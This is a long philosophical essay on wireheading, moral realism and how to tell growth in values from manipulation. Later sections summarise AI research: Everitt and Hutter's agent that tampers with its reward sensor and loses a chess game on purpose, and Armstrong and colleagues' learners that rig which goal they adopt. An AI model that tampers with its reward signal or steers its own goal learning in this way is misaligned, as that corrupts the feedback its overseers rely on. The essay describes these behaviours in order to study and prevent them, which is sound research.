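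The reader objected that if valutrons really caused value, nobody would prefer cooking to stabbing when stabbing had more of them. People would discover, perhaps to their surprise, that they valued stabbing. The writer replied that some terrible joker must then be interfering with people's brains. This suspicion is reasonable, because a particle that changed what people cared about would work just like the drug. The reader had confused making something valuable with making people value it. A fair test must therefore change only what the father believes about the moral truth and let him respond to that belief.

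The signal-seeker has no interest in moral truth, so he carries on as before. The non-hedonist realist would try to stop putting his daughter first, but he might fail and feel guilty. The hedonist realist would try to stop pursuing pleasure if he accepted the proof. Hewitt would probably look for a mistake in it, since she thinks the goodness of pleasure follows from the concept of goodness. A realist who loved his daughter more than he wanted to be right would act like the anti-realist.

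The pill divides the fathers in the same way as the current. The signal-seeker doesn't care whether he goes on wanting a strong signal as long as he gets one, so he takes the pill unless it would make him careless about his supply. The hedonist realist takes it if it will increase total pleasure, but not while other people still need his help, because a man who wants only tea won't help them. The anti-realist refuses because tea does nothing for his daughter, and the non-hedonist realist refuses because being easy to satisfy doesn't make a value truer. A pill that makes a man love helium, offered with a proof that helium is what matters, would distinguish these two, because only the realist would have a reason to take it.

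The fourth test doesn't distinguish between the four fathers. The signal-seeker would wirehead anyway, as would the hedonist realist if it produced enough pleasure. The anti-realist judges by his present values, and the non-hedonist realist thinks a drug can make someone approve of a mistake. The latter might listen to a future self who had learned more about morality, but the drug teaches him nothing. The test would identify only a fifth father, who judges each future by the values he would hold in it.

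The two tests, the current and the proof, are enough to tell all four apart. Someone's response to the current shows whether he wants the good feeling or the thing the feeling is about, and his response to the proof shows whether he would give up what he cares about for the sake of moral truth. In practice, nobody can run the second test because nobody has such a proof, and people may be bad at predicting what they would do if they had one.

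### Creeping minimalism

The reader who invented valutrons also asked whether the writer would treat personal values differently if they had a basis in reality. If not, the reader suggested, calling them "subjective" adds nothing. The English philosopher R. M. Hare had similar doubts. According to Hewitt, Hare thought that nobody could point to a difference between values being objective and not being objective, and that the two sides were saying the same thing in different words.

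James Dreier named this difficulty the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Minimalism, he writes, "sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts". A minimalist about truth thinks that "It is true that cruelty is wrong" means no more than "Cruelty is wrong." An expressivist can already say that cruelty is wrong, so she can also say that this is true. She can treat "fact" and "property" the same way, so that calling it a fact that cruelty is wrong, or saying that cruelty has the property of wrongness, only repeats that cruelty is wrong. Quasi-realism lets her add that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Eventually the expressivist can say everything the realist can.

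Dreier's solution is to compare how the two sides explain moral belief. Suppose a realist and an expressivist each explain what it is for the father to believe that neglecting his daughter is wrong. The realist has to mention wrongness, because in her view the father's belief is about that property, as a belief about gold is about gold. The expressivist can describe the father's disapproval of neglect and his plans to avoid it without mentioning wrongness. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, thinks this solution is almost correct and proposes an improved version.

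Street uses a different test, which applies to Yudkowsky's view that "right" refers to a question fixed by our actual values. On such a view, if we and creatures with other attitudes call different things good, the two groups are only using the word in different senses. No standard independent of everyone's attitudes shows that either group is mistaken. Street therefore classes such views as anti-realist, even though their defenders can say that cruelty would still be wrong if our attitudes changed.

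Minimalism makes the test with the proof harder to apply. For an expressivist, accepting that it is wrong to put his daughter first partly consists in disapproving of doing so. He can't sincerely accept the proof and go on caring about her with a clear conscience. As long as he approves of his devotion, he will say that the proof must contain an error. An internalist realist may say the same and stay devoted to his daughter, because he expects that a real moral truth would move him once he understood it. An externalist realist is easier to recognise, because he might accept the proof and obey it without feeling any attraction to its conclusion.

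The internalist realist and the anti-realist still expect different things from other people. The realist thinks the woman at the wall would agree with him if she understood everything, so he has a reason to keep explaining, whereas the anti-realist thinks she might understand everything and still disagree.

Realists and anti-realists may also treat strangers differently. Hewitt argues that believing in realism puts pressure on people to correct their bias towards themselves, while believing in anti-realism does not put the same pressure on them. Someone who thinks that a child's pain is bad from no particular point of view has a reason to ask why he does so much more about it when the child is his own. An anti-realist who dislikes favouritism can ask the same question, but his theory doesn't require him to dislike it. Hewitt defends this claim about human motivation with philosophical argument,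 not experiments. If she is right, both fathers will refuse the button, but the realist is more likely to feel uneasy about how little he does for other people's daughters.

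## Which changes to our values are growth, and which are wireheading?

A person who judges every future by her present values will refuse any change to them that she doesn't already want. The violinist can refuse the surgeon for this reason, but a slave owner in 1780 could also have used it to refuse to read an abolitionist pamphlet because it might persuade him. People who want their values both to last and to improve therefore need a way to tell improvement from damage.

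Three people's values change. A student finds string quartets dull, studies them for four years and comes to love them. A prisoner longs for freedom when his sentence begins, but ten years later he no longer wants it. A surgeon alters a man's brain so that he is content with whatever happens. All three end up satisfied and would defend their new values. Most people would still say that the student has grown, that prison has taken something from the prisoner, and that the surgeon has wireheaded the third man. A useful criterion for telling growth from wireheading would explain these judgments without assuming them.

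### What a fully informed person would want

Information often seems to improve what people want. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives two examples. A thirsty person stops wanting a drink after learning that it is poison, and a person who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this after learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused.

David Lewis built a theory of value on a similar idea. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), first published in 1989, he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it, so an addict doesn't value the drug he craves if he wishes he didn't crave it. The ideal conditions were the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing as completely as we can what having the thing would be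 like.

This handles the student fairly well. If she could imagine how a quartet sounds to a trained listener, she would probably want to hear it that way. The prisoner would probably want to want freedom again if he could vividly imagine going wherever he liked. But suppose he will never get out. On Railton's version of the theory, what matters is what his fully informed self would want him to want in his actual situation, and that self, if kind, might prefer that he stop longing for something he can't have.

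The contented man is the hardest case, because anyone who fully understood what perfect contentment was like might come to want it. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, suggested that a friendly artificial intelligence might tell us we would prefer to be wireheads if we knew what it felt like.

### Can someone be wrong about not wanting the wire?

In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (Sotala, 2010), Kaj Sotala answered the argument that wireheads would approve of their condition afterwards. He had first read Wei Dai as making this argument and later corrected himself, but his answer to it is still useful. He imagined "anti-wireheading", in which someone rewires a person to feel excruciating pain and also to seek more of it. If the pain stopped, she would hurry to bring it back. She would endorse her condition, but few people would conclude that she had been mistaken to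 want to avoid it. The contented man's approval of his operation is no better evidence that he would have been mistaken to want to avoid it.

Because wanting and pleasure can occur separately, Sotala added, a surgeon could design a wire that people always enjoyed but still wanted to turn off. Whether a wirehead wants to continue depends on how the surgeon set up the wire. From this Sotala concluded that people can be wrong about what they will like but not about what they want. If trying something makes a person want it, the experience has changed what she wants rather than corrected a mistake about what she wanted before.

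His readers thought this went too far. One described a man who refuses sushi, gives in to a friend, and then eats it all the time. We would naturally say he was mistaken about sushi. Another reader explained why the wire is different. The man refused sushi because he expected to dislike it, and trying it showed him he was wrong. Someone who refuses the wire already correctly expects to enjoy it immensely, so trying it wouldn't correct the belief behind her refusal.

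Wei Dai listed ways in which a person's wants can change. He thought a change acceptable if it came from working out a logical consequence, getting new evidence or correcting an old error in reasoning, and unacceptable if it came from a new error or accidental brain damage. Whether forgetting and deliberate changes to the brain were acceptable depended on the case. He counted learning what the wire feels like as new evidence. By the same test, he said, someone who learned what anti-wireheading felt like would refuse it.

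He then asked Sotala to imagine choosing between two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream, one red and one blue. In the example, Sotala prefers the red one because he likes red, but a machine predicts that he would choose the blue one if he knew how both tasted. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he already wanted the better taste. But someone who wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue would have no reason to switch. Similarly, someone who wants the best life she can have without the wire won't change her mind when she learns how good the wire feels.

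They also disagreed about what it would mean to know how the wire feels. Sotala argued that a memory of the bliss, without any emotional pull, would only repeat what everyone already knows, that the wire is extremely pleasant. A memory that also brought a craving would do more than inform. Even a brief trial might alter the person who was supposed to judge it, as with Kornblith's rats. Anyone who uses full acquaintance as a criterion must therefore decide which effects of an experience teach a person something and which do damage, and that is close to the question the criterion was meant to answer.

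When each change to a person's mind makes the next one look good, that is weak evidence that the changes lead somewhere good. Another reader thought that refusing to wirehead was just a prejudice. On this reader's argument, you could welcome a series of small improvements to your mind, each making the next look good, until you were one step below a total wirehead and could see that the last step was worth taking. But a series of small changes could lead someone to oppose wireheading in the same way.

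### Can one adviser know every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a more general difficulty. Some choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, determine what sort of person the chooser will become. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, contrasts these with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, where your tastes will be the same whichever you eat. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. An ideal adviser could appreciate both lives from the inside only if she could become either person. Rosati argued that such a changeable adviser would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

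Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He suggests requiring the adviser to know only as much as the actual person can know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the objection succeeds against the usual version of the theory, because nobody can occupy two conflicting points of view at once.

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel considered letting the adviser live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next, and then recover all the memories together. The LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author set out his objections to the idea. A violinist who remembers years of staring at a wall may not see them as she did while she was living them, and recovering the memories of so many lives at once might drive the adviser mad. The adviser might also compare her actual self with the best lives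 she has known and decide that someone so limited would be better off dead.

They suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A machine would simulate versions of a person who had developed in different ways, and these versions would vote and trade with one another, so no member would have to hold every point of view. But the result would depend on which versions were included, and they worry that some would be insane and still get a vote. If most ways of extending a life ended in wireheading, a fair sample of them would give the wireheads a majority.

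An adviser also has to care about the person she advises. Shemmer points out that a fully informed self with different goals might want the actual person to work hard for no good reason. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also worried that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a mother who had lived every possible life, with thousands of different children, might no longer love her son as she does now.

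An anti-realist must also explain why information should matter so much. A realist can say that informed people are better at detecting what is valuable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, quotes the objection that philosophers who appeal to ideal responses usually think the response itself makes a thing valuable, rather than detecting its value. They therefore need another reason to prefer the informed response to the one people actually have. The anti-realist can answer that most people already want to know what they are choosing, which is a good answer but relies on people's present values.

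### How the change came about

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster considered how people form their preferences. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called preferences that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what people can get.

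In his account, this shrinking happens unintentionally, because it hurts to want something out of reach. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains himself to want different things, as a Stoic does. He also contrasted it with learning, which is harder to reverse. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes again, but a student who has learned to hear a quartet won't go back to finding it dull when easier music becomes available.

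The student passes Elster's test because she chose to study and could have stopped. The prisoner fails it if his longing faded only because it hurt. He would pass if he had read the Stoics and practised until the locked door no longer troubled him, even though he might want no more than the prisoner who simply adapted. Many people would accept this difference and admire the Stoic.

Whether a change can be reversed is a less reliable guide to whether it was growth. A prisoner who has adapted deeply may miss his cell after his release, and the contented man will never return to his old wants by himself, so by this test both would seem to have learned something.

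The contented man fails if the surgeon operated without asking him. But if he had read about the operation, thought it over for a year and then asked for it, his change would be as deliberate as the Stoic's. One of Sotala's readers, rwallace, argued that rewiring his brain would be acceptable only if he gave informed consent first. That is a sensible rule about what people may do to one another, but someone can consent to a change that will destroy what he cares about.

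In another reader's example of how this might happen, Jane Doe wants to want to exercise, so she modifies her own preferences but gets the calibration wrong. She ends up on a treadmill day and night and never wants to get off. She made the change freely and for a good reason, but it left her unable to see that it had gone wrong.

The way a value changed can also make growth look suspicious. A girl whose parents force her to practise the piano may love it at 20, though she didn't choose to start and couldn't have stopped. A man may lose his contempt for foreigners because a foreign family moves in next door and he comes to like them. He never planned to change, but most people would say he has improved.

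Separating reasons from causes only partly helps us tell growth from wireheading. Study changes the brain, as surgery does, and a student comes to love a quartet by listening repeatedly until she hears more in it, rather than by being persuaded. We can call this learning only if we think the music had something in it worth hearing. But a man made content by surgery might also say that he now notices how pleasant everything is.

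Even when someone has clearly lost something, it may be unclear what others should do. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether carers should consider the former values of people with dementia, who may stop caring about things that used to matter to them. People don't ordinarily consider someone's past values when deciding what is good for her now. If a former violinist with dementia is happy with television jingles, her friends can think that she has lost music through her illness and still leave the television on.

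### Reaching for a value before having it

The philosopher Agnes Callard argued in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can work towards a value they don't yet have. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class. The student can't say she listens because the music is beautiful, since she hardly hears its beauty yet. She might listen to get a good mark, but then she would have no reason to listen after the exam. Callard thinks the student can also act on a "proleptic" reason, which means she knows her grasp of the value is incomplete and expects to understand it better later.

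While she is learning, the student takes her boredom as a sign that she is listening poorly, not that the music is bad. She judges her responses by the standards of the listener she already wants to become.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, used a related idea to answer Rosati, who had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replied that the person's own ideals are among those motives. A timid man who admires courage, for instance, already has a reason to want to become braver.

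Callard's criterion sorts the original three cases as most people would. The student worked toward her new value, while the prisoner only lost an old one and the contented man was changed by surgery, without any effort of his own. Callard's criterion also handles the voluntary operation better than Elster's does. A monk who tries to become content with anything may spend 30 years at it, and if he notices along the way that he is becoming indifferent to other people's suffering, he can change course. The surgeon's patient and Jane Doe skip the stages at which they could have noticed this.

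But the girl at the piano and the man with foreign neighbours didn't reach for their new values either. The criterion also admits people it should exclude. Suppose a young man admires a ruthless gang leader and works for years to stop feeling pity. He treats each pang as a weakness and looks to the man he hopes to become, much as the student does. We could deny that this is growth because hardness isn't worth acquiring, but we would then be judging his goal and not how he pursued it.

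The philosopher L. A. Paul doubted that people can assess some changes beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagined being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. You can't imagine what it is like, and it will change what you care about, so you can't choose by picturing how much you would enjoy each life. Your friends' enthusiasm is poor evidence too, since becoming vampires may have caused it. Paul thought having a first child is similar in important ways.

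Paul suggested that people could instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That is reasonable for the student, but a curious person could choose the wire for the same reason. Paul's argument is weaker against a refusal that doesn't depend on how the experience will feel. The father doesn't know what the wire is like, but he can predict that he will stop calling his daughter.

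The table shows how the criteria sort the cases.

| Criterion | The student | The prisoner | The man content with anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a fully informed person want the change? | Yes, if that person has a trained ear | Probably not, unless he can never be free | Unclear, because full acquaintance might create the desire |
| Did the change come about in the right way? | Yes | No, unless he trained himself | No, unless he asked for the operation |
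| Did the person reach for the new value? | Yes | No, unless he sought detachment | No |

Callard's criterion does best, but people can't apply any of the three without already having views about which experiences are informative, which influences are acceptable or which goals are worth pursuing. An anti-realist can use her own views. This isn't completely circular, because the student can approve of teaching and disapprove of brain surgery before she knows which music she will end up loving.

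One of Sotala's readers proposed turning this into a procedure. People would ask what they would want after undergoing only the changes they now want, then ask again as the person they would have become. The reader noted that the answer almost certainly depends on the order of the changes, so one person might have many acceptable future selves. Another reader objected to letting the process run for long, because he did not trust the opinions of whoever his ideal self would want to become.

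### Parents and poultry-keepers

All three criteria require someone who exists before the change and can judge it, choose it or work towards it, but parents shape the values of children who can't yet do any of these.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis wrote that he believed cultures everywhere had recognised a single objective morality, which he called the Tao. Teachers who accept it pass on standards that bind them as well as their pupils, and he compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. He then imagined a generation that no longer believes in the Tao and can decide what all later people will value. He called the few who hold this power the Conditioners, and compared them to poultry-keepers, who treat young birds as suits purposes "of which the birds know nothing".

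Suppose a Roman father teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. According to C. S. Lewis, the father is helping his son see something true if he believes this himself, but is conditioning his son if he doesn't believe it and only finds it useful for young men to think so.

C. S. Lewis thought that real moral improvement had to come from within the Tao. *Lewis on Objective Value*, a set of lecture notes, lists growth in our knowledge of the Tao as one of the things he meant by improvement. A realist can therefore say that values grow when people learn more of the moral truth. But she still has to tell learning from drift. For example, many people who share most of the values of Lewis's Roman father would say that he was wrong about war, and she has to decide which of the two explains their disagreement with him.

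Carlsmith observes that it would be frightening if the absence of a moral truth made teachers tyrants, but that this doesn't show a moral truth exists. The charge of tyranny would also apply to any anti-realist mother who taught her son to share his toys. She could try to teach him only what he would endorse anyway, but a small child may have no settled outlook to consult. Carlsmith describes the child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and thinks adults also keep shaping one another through friendship, love and art.

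He thinks C. S. Lewis confused two kinds of influence. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would care only about paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and be glad to be alive. Creating Bob is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain. Nor is Bob a slave because someone predicted what he would choose. He still acts on his own motives, and all motives have causes of some kind.

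This is a good reply to the charge of tyranny, though Carlsmith says it doesn't solve every problem. It also makes one kind of wireheading harder to criticise. A generation that created only people who were content with anything would not override anyone's values, and its descendants would be glad to exist. Those who object to such a future would have to appeal to what they care about now, such as music and freedom.

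Part of the contrast between the old birds and the poultry-keepers survives without moral realism. A mother who values honesty and tries to live by it can teach it sincerely, and when her son catches her lying, he can hold her to the same standard. If she had taught it only to make him easier to manage, she wouldn't accept his complaint. But sincerity doesn't guarantee good values, as Hector's prayer for his son shows.

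### When people can engineer what they want

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about artificial intelligence, considers machines that try to learn what humans value and then act on it. He argues that their target is fairly clear while human values change slowly, but becomes poorly defined once people can engineer those values. Genetic engineering, brain implants, new drugs and highly persuasive machines could change them quickly. He compares the result to a self-driving car that goes wherever a weather-vane on its own bonnet points.

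A machine that learns from people and can influence what they teach it may make their wants simple and easy to satisfy, like the machine that would make its programmer crave iron. Gandhi's reason for refusing the murder pill wouldn't stop it, because changing what people want wouldn't change its own goal.

Dearnaley thinks that counting only the values people would have if nobody had tampered with them could rule out methods that plainly damage people, such as terror or addiction to wireheading. But every child grows up under some influence, so we can't learn what humans truly value from any single upbringing. The closest thing to an untampered upbringing may be life among hunter-gatherers, who would have no considered views on most modern questions. The values of the late 2020s have a similar drawback, because people then will have had little experience of the new technologies. Averaging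 values over a longer period would only slow the change in values.

In Dearnaley's more troubling case, most people at each stage think carefully and approve of the next small change, with no tampering that anyone at the time would object to. After many stages, their descendants have values that the first generation would reject completely, even after understanding them. Yet every step might meet all three criteria, since each generation could be well informed, choose freely and aspire to the values the next one comes to hold.

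One reader replied that new facts should change what people value as a means, but not what they value for its own sake. On this view, a well-designed machine would fix people's final values at the start and let people learn better ways to achieve them. Dearnaley answered that people don't divide their values so neatly, and that they evolved to like sweet food, fairness and colourful flowers with nothing to mark which were only means. The student's case also counts against the proposal, because a machine that had fixed her final values when she enrolled would have prevented her from coming to love quartets for their own sake.

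The first generation could instead try to foresee the whole sequence of changes and judge its end result. That might prevent a gradual slide into wireheading. But if someone had shown the slave owners of 1780 a society in which their great-grandchildren worked for the descendants of slaves, many would have called it a catastrophe and tried to prevent it.

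## What would a value system need in order to avoid both outcomes?

People can foresee how their values might change and still not know which changes to accept. Four requirements would give them more guidance. These are drawn from the arguments so far, and no single author proposes them as a set.

1. The values are about the world, not about the valuer's own signal or beliefs.
2. The valuer judges any change to them by standards she holds before the change.
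3. Evidence and argument can still revise them.
4. No revision counts in its own favour because it makes the values easier to satisfy.

None of these four requirements refers to a truth independent of what people value. An anti-realist can therefore meet them all without agreeing to give up human values for the sake of such a truth.

### What fails without each requirement

Suppose the father meets the other three requirements but wants only a good feeling, or only to believe that his daughter is well. By his present standards, the button or the doctored letters give him what he wants, and no one can show him otherwise by argument.

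Suppose a man cares about his daughter's life but judges each change to his values by the standards he would have afterwards. He would accept a pill that made him devote himself to producing helium, because he would approve of it once he had taken it. Helium is hard to produce, so a ban on changes that make values easier to satisfy wouldn't rule out the pill. Such a ban therefore can't replace the requirement that he judge changes by the values he holds beforehand.

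If evidence and argument couldn't revise people's values, the father would be safe from the pill, but the abolitionist's pamphlet couldn't change the slave owner's values either.

The harm from dropping the rule about ease is harder to see, because someone can do it while apparently just following the evidence.

### A house or a brother

Suppose the father has a free year and wants to spend it on whatever matters most to his daughter. He thinks it equally likely that she wants to make peace with her brother or to have a house of her own. Reconciling them would be hard, so his best efforts would do her only 4 units of good if she wants that. He is a builder, so a house would be easy, and building one would do her 10 units of good if she wants that. Work on one goal does nothing towards the other.

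He can ask her openly. Half the time he will learn that she wants the house, and he will achieve 10. The other half he will learn that she wants peace with her brother, and he will achieve 4, for an average of 7. Or he can ask, "Wouldn't you love a house?", knowing that she is too polite to say no. He will then accept her answer and build one.

| What he does | Scored by what he later believes she wants | Scored by his present uncertainty |
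|---|---|---|
| Asks openly and acts on the answer | 7 | 7 |
| Asks the leading question and builds a house | 10 | 5 |
| Builds a house without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Works on the reconciliation without asking | 2 | 2 |

The leading question looks best if he scores it by the goal he will later accept, because it guarantees that he will accept the goal he is good at achieving. It is worth only 5 given his present uncertainty about what she wants, since there is an even chance that he will build a house for someone who wanted her brother back. He would do as well by building without asking, because he learns nothing from her answer.

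He could claim to have met the other three requirements. He cares about her rather than his own beliefs, he already thought he should settle such questions by asking her, and he changed his mind because of her answer. But anyone who is willing to learn has to give his later view some authority over his present one, and he can abuse this by choosing what his later view will be.

Ease can still affect what he does. If asking openly required a journey that reduced the value of asking by 3 units, to 4, he would do better to build the house without asking. He would choose the house because it would do more good if he were right, while still thinking the chances were even. But the ease of building a house must not make him more confident that she wants one.

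The figures assume that he can measure both kinds of good on one scale. That assumption was the problem with comparing the violinist's score for music with her altered self's score for the wall. It is less of a problem here because he is comparing two ways of helping the same daughter by his own present standards, which people do all the time, if only roughly.

### Treating reward as evidence

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter expressed the rule about ease mathematically in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats its reward signal as evidence about an unknown "true utility function", the rule that gives each state of the world its correct score. In their main example, a judge watches the agent play chess and sends a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent doesn't know at first which positions are wins and has to infer this from the rewards. It can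 also tamper with its sensor, which may make the reward it receives differ from the one the judge sent.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will receive reward r in state s, allowing for any tampering. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the resulting probability that state s deserves reward r. When a reward arrives, the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

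```
C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)
```

C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives state s the score r, and 0 otherwise. This makes openness to evidence precise.

Treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. The agent rules out every utility function that disagrees with the reward it receives, so all the remaining functions assign the state a utility equal to that reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that maximises this utility behaves exactly like one that maximises reward.

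They illustrate this with an agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores the loss −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it +1. Both score the neutral position 0. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. That reading rules out the more probable function, so the agent concludes that losing was right.

To prevent this, they restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to and for every reward r,

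```
B(r | s) = C(r | s)
```

The agent must be exactly as likely to receive each reward as it thinks the state is to deserve it. In the chess example, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 after fixing the sensor, but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves it, so it may not fix the sensor. Combining the restriction with Bayes' rule gives

```
C(u) = Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
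```

where the sum covers all possible rewards. The right-hand side is the average of the beliefs the agent might end up with, weighted by how likely it is to receive each reward. This average must equal its present belief. What it observes can still change its mind, but its decision to make the observation can't shift its beliefs in a direction it could have predicted. Similarly, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't convince anyone that there is milk inside, though seeing milk should.

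The father can apply the same test. If he asks openly, he is equally likely to become certain that his daughter wants a house or certain that she doesn't, so the average of his possible later probabilities is 0.5, the same as his present one. If he asks the leading question, he will always become certain that she wants a house, so the average is 1. More generally, if someone can predict which way an inquiry will change his mind, he has either arranged the answer or should have changed his mind already.

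Under the restriction, the value of an action a becomes

```
V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)
```

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and the sum covers all states and utility functions. The agent now scores each outcome by its present uncertainty, as in the right-hand column of the father's table. Losing the chess game is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

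Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reward-driven agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor worked properly.

Their proof assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal, and that at least one available action satisfies the restriction. It also assumes that the agent doesn't tamper with its sensor by accident, and that nothing it does can change which utility function is the true one. The proof covers only an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

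Even with the restriction, the agent needs values about the world. One possible utility function scores a state by whatever the sensor reports. Tampering with the sensor would satisfy that function directly, and the agent could never use its rewards to rule the function out, because every reward would be consistent with it.

### Learning that a learner can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that keep learning their goal while they pursue it. In one example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, they can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

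A learning process is riggable if the learner's choices can change the goal it ends up with on average. A riggable learner may act against every goal it could adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 unit whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 that medicine offers, even though asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career.

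Such a learner may also refuse to learn. In a simulation, an agent could walk to some money, worth 10 points to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 points for each step. The agent knew that both its parents would recommend medicine, but until it asked one of them, it gave banking and medicine equal weight, so it valued the money at 5. It went to the money without asking and gave itself a score of 4.9. Under the goal its parents would have given it, the score was −0.1. Similarly, a man might avoid his doctor because he knows she will tell him to stop drinking.

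Keeping the average fixed isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal will be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so reversing the goal doesn't rig the process. But the agent will still reverse it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

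The rule about ease therefore needs a stronger condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceability. In an uninfluenceable process, the right goal depends only on facts the learner can't change, and the learner's actions affect only how much it finds out about those facts. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells a machine to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, the machine can write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that people would have put in the envelope had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. Similarly, the father could try to work out what his daughter would have said if he hadn't suggested a house.

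### What could make a utility function true?

An anti-realist can accept a "true utility function" without accepting an external moral truth. In the chess example it is the standard the judge applies, and in the father's case it is what his daughter wants. These are facts about people, and someone can be mistaken about them even if no moral truth exists. When the father is unsure of his own values, the relevant fact may be what he would endorse on reflection. A realist could use the same mathematics to learn about a moral truth.

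If the true function describes what people value, someone must specify whose values count and when. Suppose the true function is whatever the daughter will want next year. The father could then spend the winter persuading her to want a house, which would change the truth and not just the evidence for it. The surgeon who alters the violinist does something similar. The mathematical model rules this out through the assumption that the agent can't affect the true function. The father can rule it out by counting only what his daughter values now, including her present views about which changes she would welcome.

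Goetz thought a value couldn't be separated from the mind and surroundings of the person who holds it, so he would doubt that there is always such a function to find. On his account, the father can still find out whether his daughter wants a house, but perhaps nothing about her now determines what she would want in a world without houses or families. If so, there would be no fact for the father's even odds to be about, so he couldn't gain the 7 units by learning honestly.

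*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example of how people extend their values to new circumstances. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Knowing only that landowners preferred unlimited control would not have been enough to decide whether to make an exception. People also had to know why landowners wanted control to see that aeroplanes hardly interfered with those purposes.

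Sotala provisionally defines values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that she comes to value for their own sake. If he is right, we can learn her values by studying how she thinks as well as what she chooses. This reduces Goetz's doubt but does not remove it, because the same concept may extend to a very strange situation in more than one way.

### If there is no true set of values

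In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on how machines might learn human values, Steiner denies that people have a single true set of values. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they try hard to maximise it. For example, a school that tries only to raise scores on a short test may end up teaching just the answers.

People usually explain this by saying that the measure no longer matches their true values. Steiner objects that humans are physical systems, and anyone who says what a human wants has to choose how to describe that system. A reluctant addict can be described as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, and both descriptions may fit everything he does.

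In the final essay, *Goodhart*, Steiner recasts Goodhart's law as a disagreement between accounts of what people want. Trying very hard to satisfy one account can lead to circumstances in which the result is bad according to other reasonable accounts. Steiner believes people in such circumstances would find that the idea of human preferences had stopped making sense, not that they had reached a hidden paradise.

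Steiner therefore wants machines to respect a broad range of what people care about and to be cautious about pushing the world into very unfamiliar states. Steiner also wants them to describe people in ways those people would accept. This last requirement is circular, because learning how people want to be described requires already describing them somehow, but Steiner considers that acceptable.

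Suppose that on one reasonable description of the daughter she wants the house, on another she wants peace with her brother, and no further fact favours either description. The house would be worth 10 on the first description and nothing on the second. The father could instead help her rent a flat near her brother, which would be worth 3 on both. If he weights the descriptions equally, the house has the higher average, at 5, but someone who shared Steiner's caution might prefer the flat because the house is worth nothing on one description.

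Even if no fact settles what a person wants overall, there can sometimes be a fact about whether a machine serves her, though a critic of Steiner argued otherwise. The flat helps the daughter on both descriptions, and the drug that makes the father want only tea fails on any description of his present values that he would accept. The four requirements can still exclude changes like the drug, but they don't determine which change is better when reasonable descriptions disagree.

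Another reader pointed out that sometimes every option leads to an unfamiliar situation, because the future differs from the past. Steiner's advice is least useful in those cases, since no cautious choice is available.

### Keeping values and revising them

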